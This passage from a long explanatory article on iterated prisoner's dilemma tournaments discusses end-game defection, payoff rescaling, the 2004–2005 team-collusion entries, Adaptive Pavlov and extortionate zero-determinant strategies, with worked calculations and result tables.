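| D3 | 598 | 598 | 598 | 594 |

D1 does best against D0, D2 against D1, and D3 against D2. In each case, a player earns 2 more points by starting to defect one round before the opponent than by starting in the same round. If players keep moving their first defection one round earlier, they end up defecting from round 1.

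But each extra defection also has a cost. D2 scores less than D1 against Tit for Tat, because it gives up a round of mutual cooperation. A program that already defects in the last k rounds gains 2 points by starting one round earlier if its opponent also has k closing defections, and 1 point if the opponent has k + 1. It loses 2 points if the opponent has fewer than k. If p with a subscript is the share of opponents with that many closing defections, starting earlier pays only when

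2·p_k + p_(k+1) > 2·(p_0 + … + p_(k−1)).

The right-hand side is zero for the first closing defection, so it raises the score whenever some opponents play Tit for Tat. Each additional one raises the score only if enough opponents plan to stop cooperating at about the same time. In Axelrod's first tournament, the two nice programs that defected in the last two rounds would have scored 602 instead of 600 against each of the other six nice programs if they had defected only in the last round.

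Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, say that each rule of this kind dominates the one that stops cooperating a round later. This is true only after the players have ruled out every rule that cooperates even longer. For example, D2 does not dominate D1 while Tit for Tat remains possible.

The amounts at stake near the end are also small. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) points out that in a 100-round game, two cooperating players already have 297 points each before the last round, nearly three times what they would get by defecting throughout.

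### The 2011 LessWrong tournament

In 2011 a member of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, ran a tournament in which every entrant knew that matches would last exactly 100 rounds. *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory* gives the rules. The payoffs were 7, 4, 1 and 0, and no strategy played its own copy in the round robin. The organiser received 25 entries, with 21 distinct strategies among them, and added Random to the pool. Four of the entries were Always Defect.

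Fifteen of the strategies were meant to cooperate until near the end. Six of them called for no closing defections, seven for one, one for two and one for three.

The strategy with two closing defections, by a user called malthrin, won the round robin. If the opponent defected in the first few rounds, it gave up on cooperation. Otherwise, it played Tit for Tat until round 98. A version of Tit for Tat with one closing defection came second, and a strategy called Second Chance, which defected in the last three rounds, came third. The six strategies that planned no closing defection all finished outside the top five. Always Defect won every match except one, which it drew, but it finished below Random.

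A rough calculation shows why two closing defections suited this pool. Suppose the other fourteen cooperative strategies had all played plain Tit for Tat until their closing defections. By defecting in the last two rounds instead of only the last, malthrin's strategy would have gained 3 points against each of seven opponents and lost 3 against each of six. A third closing defection would have gained 1 point against Second Chance and lost 3 against each of the other thirteen.

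The organiser then held an evolutionary contest with 90 copies of each strategy. In each generation, the computer paired the copies at random for one match and gave each strategy a share of the next generation proportional to its total points. After 100 generations, the winner was again Malthrin's strategy and the runner-up was also the same, but a version of Tit for Tat that forgave 20% of defections took third place from Second Chance. Always Defect and Random had died out by generation 6, and only the fifteen cooperative strategies survived to the end.

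Adding opponents made more difference than changing the format. When the organiser added eleven strategies collected from readers of a personal blog to the round robin, malthrin's strategy fell to about 15th of 33. It led the evolutionary contest again after 100 generations, but Second Chance won a longer run. By generation 600 only three strategies survived, two that defected in the last two rounds and Second Chance, which defected in the last three. Second Chance beat each of the others 397–390, while they scored 394 against their own copies. After 1,000 generations Second Chance had 1,374 copies and the other two had 625 between them.

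This is one step of the backward reasoning, and it happened only after the strategies that cooperated for longer had disappeared. It went no further because no surviving strategy planned to defect in the last four rounds, and the contest added no new strategies.

Always Defect may not take over even when the pool includes a strategy for every round at which cooperation could stop. A comment under the tournament's announcement describes a simulation with a population of 2,000, in which the earliest defectors to survive several hundred generations began defecting at about round 80. Strategies that defected earlier did badly at the start, when most opponents were still willing to cooperate, and died out before conditions favoured them. In an infinite population, where a strategy can become rare without disappearing, Always Defect would eventually take over.

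### When unravelling stops

Lindgren and Verendel studied this process with mutation, which keeps reintroducing strategies that have become rare. They started with a population that cooperated throughout a ten-round game. Strategies that defected in round 10 spread first, then those that began defecting in round 9, and so on until Always Defect dominated. At low mutation rates, cooperation did not return.

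Adding two further types of strategy made it possible for cooperation to return. "Followers" defect in round 1 but switch to cooperation if the opponent cooperated. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the opponent does. Followers earn the same as Always Defect in a population of defectors, so they can become common by chance, and Convincers can then profit by cooperating with them. For some payoffs, cooperation kept returning even at very low mutation rates, and longer games widened the range of payoffs for which this happened. But cooperation was common for a smaller part of each cycle when mutations were rarer.

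Cooperation among people does not necessarily unravel all the way either. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people each played about 400 ten-round games against changing anonymous partners over 20 weekdays. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. Players defected earlier and earlier in their games for about a week, and then the timing stopped changing. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, although from the second day onward they earned less than the others.

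Mao and colleagues simulated players who learned how often others defected and chose the most profitable point to stop cooperating. These players ended up defecting in every round if fewer than about 10% of the population were "resilient cooperators", people who never defected first. The payoffs explain this threshold. When everyone else always defects, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects gains 18 points against a resilient cooperator and loses 2 against a defector, compared with always defecting. Cooperating therefore scores higher on average if more than one opponent in ten is resilient. In a 200-round match with the usual payoffs, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in 399.

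The players in this experiment learned from hundreds of games, but someone who enters a program in a tournament has to choose a stopping point in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where repeated contests would settle than of what people would enter in a single one.

### Short matches

A shorter match lowers Tit for Tat's score even if no program plans a closing defection. As before, x, y and z are the shares of Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat in a pool of those three strategies. With the usual payoffs and n rounds, the earlier comparison shows that Tit for Tat outscores Always Defect when

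(2n − 4)z > x + 2ny.

| Rounds | Condition | Tit for Tat's share must exceed, if nobody enters Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat players needed per Always Cooperate, if nobody enters Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never met | – | – |
| 5 | 6z > x + 10y | 14.3% | 1.67 |
| 200 | 396z > x + 400y | 0.25% | 1.01 |

In a two-round match against Tit for Tat, Always Defect scores 5 points and then 1, the same total that each player gets from two rounds of mutual cooperation. It also scores more than Tit for Tat does against the other two strategies. With five rounds, Tit for Tat can win, but if its only rivals are defectors, it needs to make up a share of the players almost sixty times as large as with 200 rounds.

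One extra round per match can change the winner of the tournament among Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim in which each strategy also played its own copy. Always Defect came last in 200-round matches, but it would have won with four-round matches, scoring 40 points to 39 each for Tit for Tat and Grim. With five-round matches, those two would have scored 49 each to Always Defect's 48.

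Payoffs also affect how long a match must be for punishment to work. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) examines two Grim players in a match with a known last round. The analysis assumes that each player follows Grim with the same probability in every round, which rules out a plan to defect only at the end. Under that assumption, neither player gains by departing from Grim if

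(n − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

If a player has the same small chance of defecting in every round, on average half of the other n − 1 rounds remain for punishment. The expected loss is therefore (n − 1)(R − P)/2, which must be at least the immediate gain of T − R. With the usual payoffs, three rounds are enough.

### Which payoff changes matter

Some changes to the payoffs cannot affect a ranking by points. Suppose all matches have the same length, every entrant plays the same number of them, and the programs make the same moves as before. Adding 10 to each of the four payoffs then adds the same amount to every total, and multiplying all four by 10 multiplies every total by 10, so the order stays the same in both cases.

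Adding a constant to every payoff can change the ranking if match lengths vary, because an entrant that happens to play more rounds receives the constant more often. Axelrod avoided this in his second tournament by using the same five lengths for every pair. An added constant can also affect an evolutionary contest like LessWrong's. If each payoff were 100 points higher, all the strategies would have nearly equal scores, so their shares of the population would change more slowly, and a different strategy might lead after 100 generations.

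Subtracting P from all four payoffs and then dividing by R − P always gives R = 1 and P = 0. Only T and S can still vary, so sets of payoffs that look different can be compared using those two values.

| Source of payoffs | T, R, P, S | Rescaled T | Rescaled S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual values | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| LessWrong tournament | 7, 4, 1, 0 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Mao and colleagues | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 2 | −1 |
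| Rapoport and Chammah | 50, 1, −1, −50 | 25.5 | −24.5 |

The first three sets have the same temptation relative to the gain from cooperation, and differ only in what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. The last set comes from experiments with people that Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah published in 1965. Rapoport and colleagues recount that cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven sets of payoffs, and was lowest with this set.

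With t and s for the rescaled values of T and S, Tit for Tat outscores Always Defect in the pool of three strategies when

(n − t)z > −s·x + (t − 1)n·y.

The left-hand side is positive only if the match lasts more than t rounds, so Tit for Tat can outscore Always Defect only in matches longer than that. The value of t is 2 rounds with the usual payoffs and 25.5 with Rapoport and Chammah's.

### Extreme temptations

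Over 200 rounds, the payoffs 50, 1, −1 and −50 turn the condition into

349z > 49x + 9,800y.

If nobody enters Always Defect, Tit for Tat now needs about 28 players for each Always Cooperate player to stay ahead of a newcomer that always defects, compared with about one under the usual payoffs. If nobody enters Always Cooperate, the share of players that Tit for Tat needs to stay ahead of Always Defect rises from 0.25% to 12.3%. Defecting near the end of a match also becomes more tempting, because starting one round before an opponent gains 49 points, while giving up a round of mutual cooperation loses only 2.

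Rapoport and colleagues propose even more extreme payoffs, with T = 200 and S = −200 but R and P still 1 and −1. They conjecture, but did not test, that Tit for Tat might not win Axelrod's first tournament with these payoffs, because one defection after a long period of cooperation could wipe out everything the strategy had gained.

A calculation supports the conjecture if the programs keep their original rules. Tit for Tat never outscores an opponent, and two players together can earn at most 2 points per round, so Tit for Tat can earn at most 200 points in a match and 3,000 in all fifteen. Grim would average about 19,500 against Random alone, because it keeps defecting while Random cooperates in half the rounds. An opponent can exploit Grim only once per match, so Grim can lose at most 399 points in each of its other fourteen matches, and its total would still be well above 10,000.

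Tit for Tat would lose some points to late defectors, but it would lose first place mainly because it resumes cooperating with Random, while Grim exploits Random. This differs from the reason Rapoport and colleagues suggest. Entrants who knew these payoffs would also have written different programs, probably with more attention to unresponsive opponents.

### Every strategy with a limited memory

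Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied payoffs by entering every deterministic strategy of a given memory size, so the results did not depend on which programs people submitted. There are eight strategies that remember only the opponent's last move, since each consists of a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. The largest set, with strategies that remember the opponent's last three moves, has 32,768.

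Kretz tried 17 sets of payoffs, all with S = 0, and scored each tournament in two ways. One was total points in a round robin among all the strategies. The other was an elimination contest that removed every strategy with a below-average total, added up the remaining scores again, and repeated the process until one strategy was left or all the survivors tied.

When the eight strategies also played their own copies, Always Defect had the highest round-robin total under all 17 sets of payoffs. But Tit for Tat won the elimination contest under eight of those sets, and Always Defect won it under the other nine, including the usual payoffs. Tit for Tat won when T − R was no larger than P − S, meaning that a player gained no more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector.

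Raising P from 1 to 2 in the usual payoffs changes the winner. With P = 1 and 200 rounds, Tit for Tat scores 3,599 points in the eight-strategy contest, one point below the average, so the first cut removes it. With P = 2, it scores 4,096 points and survives because the average is 4,000. Later cuts remove the strategies that Always Defect can exploit, and Tit for Tat wins because it cooperates with its own copy.

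Memory changed the result even when the payoffs stayed the same. The next table lists Kretz's winners for the usual payoffs when strategies also play copies of themselves.

| What strategies remember | Number of strategies | Highest total in the round robin | Winner of the elimination contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move | 8 | Always Defect | Always Defect |
| Both players' last moves | 32 | four rules that always defect in practice | Tit for Tat and Grim, tied |
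| Opponent's last two moves | 128 | a rule that, from round 3, cooperates only if the opponent has just cooperated and then defected | the same rule with different opening moves |
| Own last move and opponent's last two | 8,192 | four rules that start by defecting | a group that includes Tit for Tat |

Among the 32 strategies that remember both players' last moves, the winner of the round robin also depended on the payoffs. Rules that always defect came first with 13 of the 17 sets of payoffs, and Grim came first with four. In the elimination contest, Tit for Tat won or tied for first with 14 of the 17 sets. In the other three, T was greater than 2R, so two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

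Kretz concludes that different payoffs produce different winners, and that knowing the payoffs meet the two standard conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, is not enough to predict the winner. No two sets of payoffs gave the same results throughout. Anyone who uses the game to model a situation without exact payoffs should therefore repeat the analysis with other values.

Kretz's pools show this sensitivity well, but they are little help in choosing a strategy for an ordinary tournament. They give equal weight to every rule, including many that nobody would submit, such as one that cooperates only after the opponent defects. Rapoport and colleagues cite Kretz's study in support of their conjecture, but Kretz tested rescaled temptations only up to 5, compared with 100.5 in their proposal.

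The study also shows that match length can affect the winner even in long matches. With eight strategies that also played their own copies, the winners stopped changing by round 16. With 128, some results took more than 2,000 rounds to settle. With 32,768, some were still changing after 30,000 rounds, but Kretz calls these results preliminary because of possible rounding errors. He recommends that researchers check whether their results change when matches are 20 rounds longer or shorter.

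## The 2004 and 2005 tournaments, where entrants could help each other

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao ran new tournaments in which one person could enter many programs. A group from the University of Southampton won the main competition in 2004 with a program that collected extra points from the group's other entries.

The organisers kept the usual payoffs and ran several competitions each year, including one close to Axelrod's original rules and one with noise. In 2005 they capped each institution at 20 programs and added a competition that allowed only one program per entrant.

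| Competition | Programs | First place | Next places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, standard rules | 223 | StarSN (Southampton) | two more Southampton programs, then Grim and OmegaTFT |
| 2004, noise | 223 | a Southampton program | two more Southampton programs, then Colm O'Riordan's program and OmegaTFT |
| 2005, standard rules | 192 | CosaNostra Godfather (Graz) | mostly members of other teams |
| 2005, 10% noise | 165 | BWIN (Southampton) | IMM01, from another team, then DBS |
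| 2005, one entry each | 50 | Adaptive Pavlov | OmegaTFT |

The figure of 223 comes from *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who competed in both years. A Wired report from October 2004, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the same figure. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) give 233 in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, probably by mistake. They also repeat a widely reported figure of 60 Southampton programs, but the Southampton team's own paper describes four teams of 28, or 112 programs.

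### Recognising a teammate

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain the Southampton method. Each team has one leader, and the rest are helpers. Every program opens with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent does. The leader has one sequence and the helpers have another. After the opening, they play as follows:

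- A helper that recognises its leader cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects, so the leader gets 5 points per round and the helper gets 0.
- Two helpers that recognise each other cooperate.
- A helper defects against everyone else.
- The leader cooperates twice with everyone else, then plays Tit for Tat.

Helpers keep checking that a supposed teammate behaves as expected, and start defecting if it does not.

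A longer opening leaves fewer rounds for exploiting helpers, but an outsider is more likely to play a shorter one by accident. There are 2^L possible openings of L moves, and the team uses two of them. Averaged over all choices of opening, the chance of mistaking an outsider for a teammate is 2/2^L, or 25% for three moves and 1.6% for seven. In tests without noise, openings of about seven moves worked best.

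Noise makes long openings unreliable, because both programs must play them without an error. With 10% noise, the chance of this for an opening of L moves is 0.9^(2L), which is 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. Rogers and colleagues addressed this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable connections. The seven-move Hamming code uses 16 of the 128 possible sequences, chosen so that any two differ in at least three places. A sequence with one wrong move is closer to the intended one than to any other, so the receiving program can correct it. The 15-move BCH code spaces its sequences further apart and can correct three errors.

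| Opening | Moves | Chance that two teammates recognise each other | Chance of telling an outsider from a teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| Hamming code | 7 | 72.3% | 87.5% |
| BCH code | 15 | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Southampton used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005. Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich's CosaNostra team relied on repeated checks instead. Its leader cooperated at agreed times and used its next two moves to signal to the helper when the next check would come. An outsider was unlikely to keep guessing the right rounds, but the method did not correct errors. In 2005, CosaNostra's leader won the standard competition but finished outside the top 25 in the noisy one. Southampton won the noisy competition with a team of the same size. The second-placed program there led another team, so Rogers and colleagues overstate the case when they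 say the other teams did poorly.

### What helpers are worth

If m of a program's N opponents give it 5 points per round instead of its usual average a, its mean score rises by

m(5 − a)/N.

Even one helper can change who wins a close tournament. Borufsen's program, which came third in Axelrod's second tournament, averaged 2.859 points per round and finished 0.020 behind Tit for Tat. One helper among its 63 opponents would have raised its average by (5 − 2.859)/63, or 0.034, and put it ahead.

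Helpers can also lower the scores of rivals by defecting against them. Suppose a pool has one leader, ten helpers and 89 outsiders that play Tit for Tat. Each program also plays its own copy. Ignoring the opening moves, the average scores per round are:

| Program | No team | Helpers cooperate with outsiders | Helpers defect against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Outsider | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
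| Helper | 3.00 | 2.97 | 1.19 |

When the helpers defect against outsiders, the leader's advantage doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 points, though the leader's own score doesn't rise. This defection also causes nearly all of the helpers' losses. It lowers each helper's score by 1.78 points per round, while letting the leader exploit them lowers it by only 0.03.

With enough helpers, a leader can win even if it plays worse than its rivals. Slany and Kienreich work out how many it needs. If the leader averages B points per round against everyone except its helpers, and the best independent program averages A, the leader wins when

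- m > N(A − B)/(5 − B), if the helpers treat outsiders well;
- m > N(A − B)/(4 − B + A), if they defect against outsiders.

With 100 opponents, A = 2.6 and B = 2.5, the leader needs five friendly helpers or three hostile ones. A leaderless group whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else outscores a group of ordinary cooperators only if it makes up more than half of the pool.

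Noise can reduce helpers' disadvantage relative to outsiders, because outsiders have trouble sustaining cooperation with each other. Rogers and colleagues tested a leader and four helpers against 18 other programs with 10% noise. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round and the helpers about 2.29, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. But many programs in that pool did not punish defection, and even Always Defect outscored Tit for Tat. None of the Southampton helpers reached the top 25 in the 2005 noisy competition.

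This difference affects how well eliminating low-scoring programs works against teams. Rogers and colleagues tried a format that removed the program with the lowest cumulative score after each round robin. Their team of five won every time, compared with 96% of the time in ordinary tournaments, because outsiders were eliminated before helpers. When elimination was based only on scores from the latest round robin, the team won 55% of the time. Elimination would probably work better in a pool like the 2005 one, where helpers scored badly.

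Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, measured how much helpers mattered in the 2005 noisy competition, where three teams each had a leader and 19 helpers. DBS, Au's own program, averaged about 260 points per match against helpers and about 530 against a large group of other programs. Au's figures imply that BWIN, the Southampton leader, got roughly 740 points from each of its helpers. When Au recalculated the scores without the matches against three helpers per team, DBS overtook IMM01. With nine helpers per team left out, DBS also overtook BWIN, so Southampton needed more than half of its helpers to win.

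### The winners of the single-entry competition

Li's *How to design a strategy to win an IPD tournament* presents Adaptive Pavlov, which won the 2005 competition that allowed only one program per entrant. It plays Tit for Tat for six rounds and then classifies its opponent by the opponent's moves. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.apavlov* gives the rules, shown here with C for cooperation and D for defection.

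| Opponent's six moves | Classification | Adaptive Pavlov's response |
|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C | cooperative | plays Tit for Tat |
| D D D D D D | Always Defect | always defects |
| D C D C D C | Suspicious Tit for Tat | cooperates twice, then plays Tit for Tat |
| D D C D D C | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, opening with defection | defects once, then cooperates |
| anything else | Random | always defects |

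It repeats the check every six rounds, and keeps the previous classification if the new moves fit none of the first four patterns.

Adaptive Pavlov's responses suit each opponent's rule. Suspicious Tit for Tat copies its two cooperative moves, which ends the alternating defections. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is about to defect in round 7, so if Adaptive Pavlov also defects in that round, both players get 1 point and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift switches to cooperation. To tell Grim from Always Cooperate, Adaptive Pavlov would have to defect, and Grim would then defect for the rest of the game. It avoids this by treating both as cooperative, so it never exploits Always Cooperate.

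OmegaTFT, Slany and Kienreich's own entry, finished 1.2% behind. It plays Tit for Tat and keeps two counters. The first counts how many times in a row the opponent has changed its move. When the count reaches three, OmegaTFT cooperates in the next two rounds. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat, these are rounds 5 and 6. Plain Tit for Tat would defect in round 6, but OmegaTFT cooperates, and both players cooperate from then on.

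The second counter detects random play. It goes up by one when the opponent changes its move, and by one when the opponent's move differs from OmegaTFT's previous move. It goes down by one when the opponent cooperates twice in a row. If it reaches eight, OmegaTFT defects for the rest of the match. In 1980, Borufsen's k42r had already combined the same two ideas, breaking cycles of retaliation and defecting against random opponents.

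Adaptive Pavlov's narrow win over 49 other programs is weak evidence that it is the better design. Li, Hingston and Kendall, in *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, recommend comparing strategies across many different pools, because the result of one competition depends on which strategies enter. Li (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports 100,000 competitions, each with ten strategies drawn from a set of 32. In those competitions, a program that played Tit for Tat for six rounds and then classified its opponent did better than Tit for Tat.

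### Whether the team broke the spirit of the game

Some critics thought Southampton had violated the spirit of the prisoner's dilemma, because the two prisoners are not supposed to communicate. Agoraphilia's blog post *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) rejected the claim that Tit for Tat had lost its title. John Quiggin, commenting on Bertram's blog post *Iterated PD* (2004), disputed that the team had really "won". But Rogers and colleagues point out that the organisers had explicitly invited researchers to enter more than one program, and Slany and Kienreich add that the call for entries allowed strategies to work together.

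The objection about communication is not very convincing, because the programs communicated only through their moves, which is also how Tit for Tat shows an opponent that it will retaliate. Recognition can even evolve without anyone designing it. A better objection is that the helpers were not trying to score points for themselves. Accepting 0 points per round against a leader makes sense only if the person who entered both programs cares about the leader's score alone. These entrants were therefore playing a different game from the one in the payoff table. They followed the rules, but their success is little evidence of how to deal with a stranger. Against strangers, the Southampton leader that won in 2004 played Tit for Tat.

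Without a limit on entries, the largest team has a huge advantage. Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 11,000 copies of one helper in 2004, but the organisers accepted only one. They calculated that another 10,000 copies would have raised their lead program's total from about 96,000 points to more than 10 million, nearly five times the total of the best Southampton program.

Limits are hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich also entered programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and put deliberate typing errors in the email to make it more believable. By their account the organisers noticed nothing, and one of these programs came fifth in the standard competition in 2005.

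Examining the programs does not settle the matter either. Slany and Kienreich prove that no method can always tell from two programs' code whether one will eventually exploit the other's cooperation in a specified way. The proof covers programs that may run for ever, so it matters less in a tournament, where the organiser can look at the moves. But the organiser cannot tell from the moves whether anyone planned the help, which is the harder problem.

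In the single-entry competition, the programs that finished 48th and 50th switched to steady cooperation against Adaptive Pavlov and OmegaTFT, even while these opponents kept defecting. They did not do this against Tit for Tat. Slany and Kienreich first suspected a hidden team, but their own program had also benefited, and they knew they had not arranged it. They concluded that Adaptive Pavlov and OmegaTFT had probably triggered the behaviour by accident when they tried to restore cooperation. If the cooperation lasted for most of a match, two such opponents out of 50 would add about 0.1 points per round to a program's usual average of 2.6.

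Programs can therefore work as a team even when each person enters only one. Several programs from the same person also don't necessarily form a team. Au entered 20 programs in the noisy competition, including nine versions of DBS, and they cooperated with most programs from other people. When Au recalculated the scores without most of these 20, the scores of most other programs fell.

In the 2004 standard competition, Southampton's 112 programs made up just over half the pool, so they also affected the ranking of the programs that belonged to no team. Grim ranked highest among these, 14% behind the winner and seven points ahead of OmegaTFT. Slany and Kienreich think the hostile helpers favoured Grim, because it stops cooperating after an opponent's first defection, while OmegaTFT occasionally tries to restore cooperation. Grim had also played 0.92% more rounds, and adjusting for that would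 put OmegaTFT ahead.

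## Extortion strategies in tournaments and in evolving populations

The helpers in the 2004 tournament gave up points because the same team had entered the program that gained from them. A player can also tilt the scores in its own favour against a stranger, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed. They described zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. They force the relation

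own payoff − P = χ(opponent's payoff − P),

where χ is greater than 1. P is what both players get if they always defect, so the extortioner takes χ times as much of the gain above that level as its opponent does.

### How one player can fix the relation

A zero-determinant strategy needs to remember only the previous round, so four probabilities of cooperating define it. The table shows how to calculate them from the usual payoffs for EXTORT-2, which has χ = 2.

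| Previous round (EXTORT-2, opponent) | Own payoff − 1 | Opponent's payoff − 1 | First figure minus twice the second | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −2 | 8/9 |
| cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −9 | 1/2 |
| defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 6 | 1/3 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability is one eighteenth of the fourth column, plus 1 if EXTORT-2 has just cooperated. After mutual cooperation, for example, this is 1 − 2/18 = 8/9. One eighteenth of the fourth column is therefore the expected change in EXTORT-2's cooperation from one round to the next.

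Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a player can't switch from cooperating to defecting more than once more often than it switches back. The fourth column must then average zero too, so EXTORT-2's average gain above 1 point is exactly twice its opponent's. Nothing in this argument depends on how the opponent plays. (Press and Dyson's own proof chooses the four probabilities to make a determinant equal zero, which gave the strategies their name.)

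EXTORT-2's two-to-one advantage is easy to check against Always Cooperate. EXTORT-2 defects with probability 1/9 after it cooperates and cooperates with probability 1/3 after it defects, so in the long run it cooperates in three quarters of rounds. It averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5 points per round, and Always Cooperate averages ¾ × 3 = 2.25. Their gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.5 and 1.25.

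In a finite match, the players' expected total scores can deviate from the relation by up to 18 points. This deviation is small over 200 rounds unless both players gain very little.

Raising χ brings an extortioner limited gains. With χ = 3, the best possible averages are 3.73 for the extortioner and 1.91 for its opponent, and as χ grows without limit they approach 4.33 and 1. An opponent that gets only 1 point per round has no reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 the players' averages are equal, and Tit for Tat is one strategy that forces this. Other zero-determinant strategies can fix the opponent's average at any value from P to R, but no player can fix its own average in this way.

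### Opponents that hold extortion down

The formula guarantees the extortioner a larger share of any gains above P, but the size of those gains depends on the opponent. Tit for Tat forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal, while EXTORT-2 forces its own gain above P to be twice its opponent's. When they play each other, both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything above P.

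If EXTORT-2 and Tit for Tat both open with cooperation, they reach permanent mutual defection after about 13 rounds on average. EXTORT-2 then finishes a 200-round match with about 228 points to Tit for Tat's 223. It usually wins the match, but two Tit for Tat players would have scored 600 each. Two copies of EXTORT-2 score only about 218 each, because they cannot both gain twice as much as the other.

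There is also a generous version, ZD-GTFT-2, which measures from R instead of P:

own payoff − R = 2(opponent's payoff − R).

When the players fall short of full cooperation, ZD-GTFT-2 therefore falls twice as far below the full-cooperation payoff as its opponent does. Its probabilities of cooperating, in the order of the table above, are 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4. The next table gives averages for very long matches without noise, calculated from the rules.

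| Opponent | EXTORT-2 | Opponent of EXTORT-2 | ZD-GTFT-2 | Opponent of ZD-GTFT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.25 | 1.63 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Tit for Tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Always Defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Own copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In a direct match, the extortionate strategy EXTORT-2 beats the generous ZD-GTFT-2 by an average of 2.33 to 1.67, but ZD-GTFT-2 scores more than EXTORT-2 against most other opponents.

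In a pool of Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat players, EXTORT-2 scores half a point per round more than Tit for Tat does against each Always Cooperate player, and 2 points less against each Tit for Tat player. It outscores Tit for Tat only if Always Cooperate players outnumber Tit for Tat players by more than four to one. Even then it can't finish first, because Always Defect scores 5 points per round against Always Cooperate and, like EXTORT-2, 1 point against everyone else.

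Press and Dyson instead had in mind an opponent that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score. Such a player does best against a fixed extortioner by cooperating fully, which benefits the extortioner even more. They simulated opponents that improved their scores in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5. In every run, the opponent reached the best score available to it, 1.59 points per round, while the extortioner averaged 3.94. But a tournament entrant normally keeps the same rule throughout, and Tit for Tat answers defection with defection however much that lowers its score.

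People facing an extortionate strategy can raise their own scores by cooperating more, but they often refuse to. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate programs outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous ones, because people held back some of their cooperation even though this lowered their own scores too. A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, supported Press and Dyson's prediction under some conditions. Extortion could outscore generosity when people knew what kind of opponent they faced and had a long time to learn, although some still didn't cooperate more.

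### Many match wins and few points

In *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) tested the new strategies in a tournament of 19 strategies. Besides the two zero-determinant strategies, the tournament included familiar ones such as Grim and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and several "probers" that defect early to see how the opponent reacts. Axelrod-Python lists the results.

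| Strategy | Place by average score | Place by match wins |
|---|---|---|
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 2 | 18 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 7 | 13 |
| Random | 8 | 8 |
| Grim | 10 | 11 |
| Joss's program | 16 | 4 |
| EXTORT-2 | 18 | 2 |

The library's developers had to guess how some of the strategies worked, because the paper leaves out details. Those details don't affect the reversal between score and match wins, which follows from the relations the two strategies enforce between their own scores and their opponents'. Which strategy finishes first depends on the pool, and ZD-GTFT-2 did less well in a larger and more varied one.

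*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) describes a tournament of 204 strategies. Each match lasted 2,000 rounds and was repeated 60 times.

| Strategy | Place by score | Points per round | Share of matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.944 | 23% |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 31 | 2.721 | 0% |
| Tit for Tat | 69 | 2.638 | 0% |
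| Collective Strategy | 182 | 1.931 | 92% |
| EXTORT-2 | 200 | 1.821 | 85% |
| Always Defect | 203 | 1.808 | 93% |

EXTORT-2 and its opponents both defected in 65% of rounds. Two greedier versions, with χ = 3 and χ = 4, finished next to it, in 202nd and 201st place.

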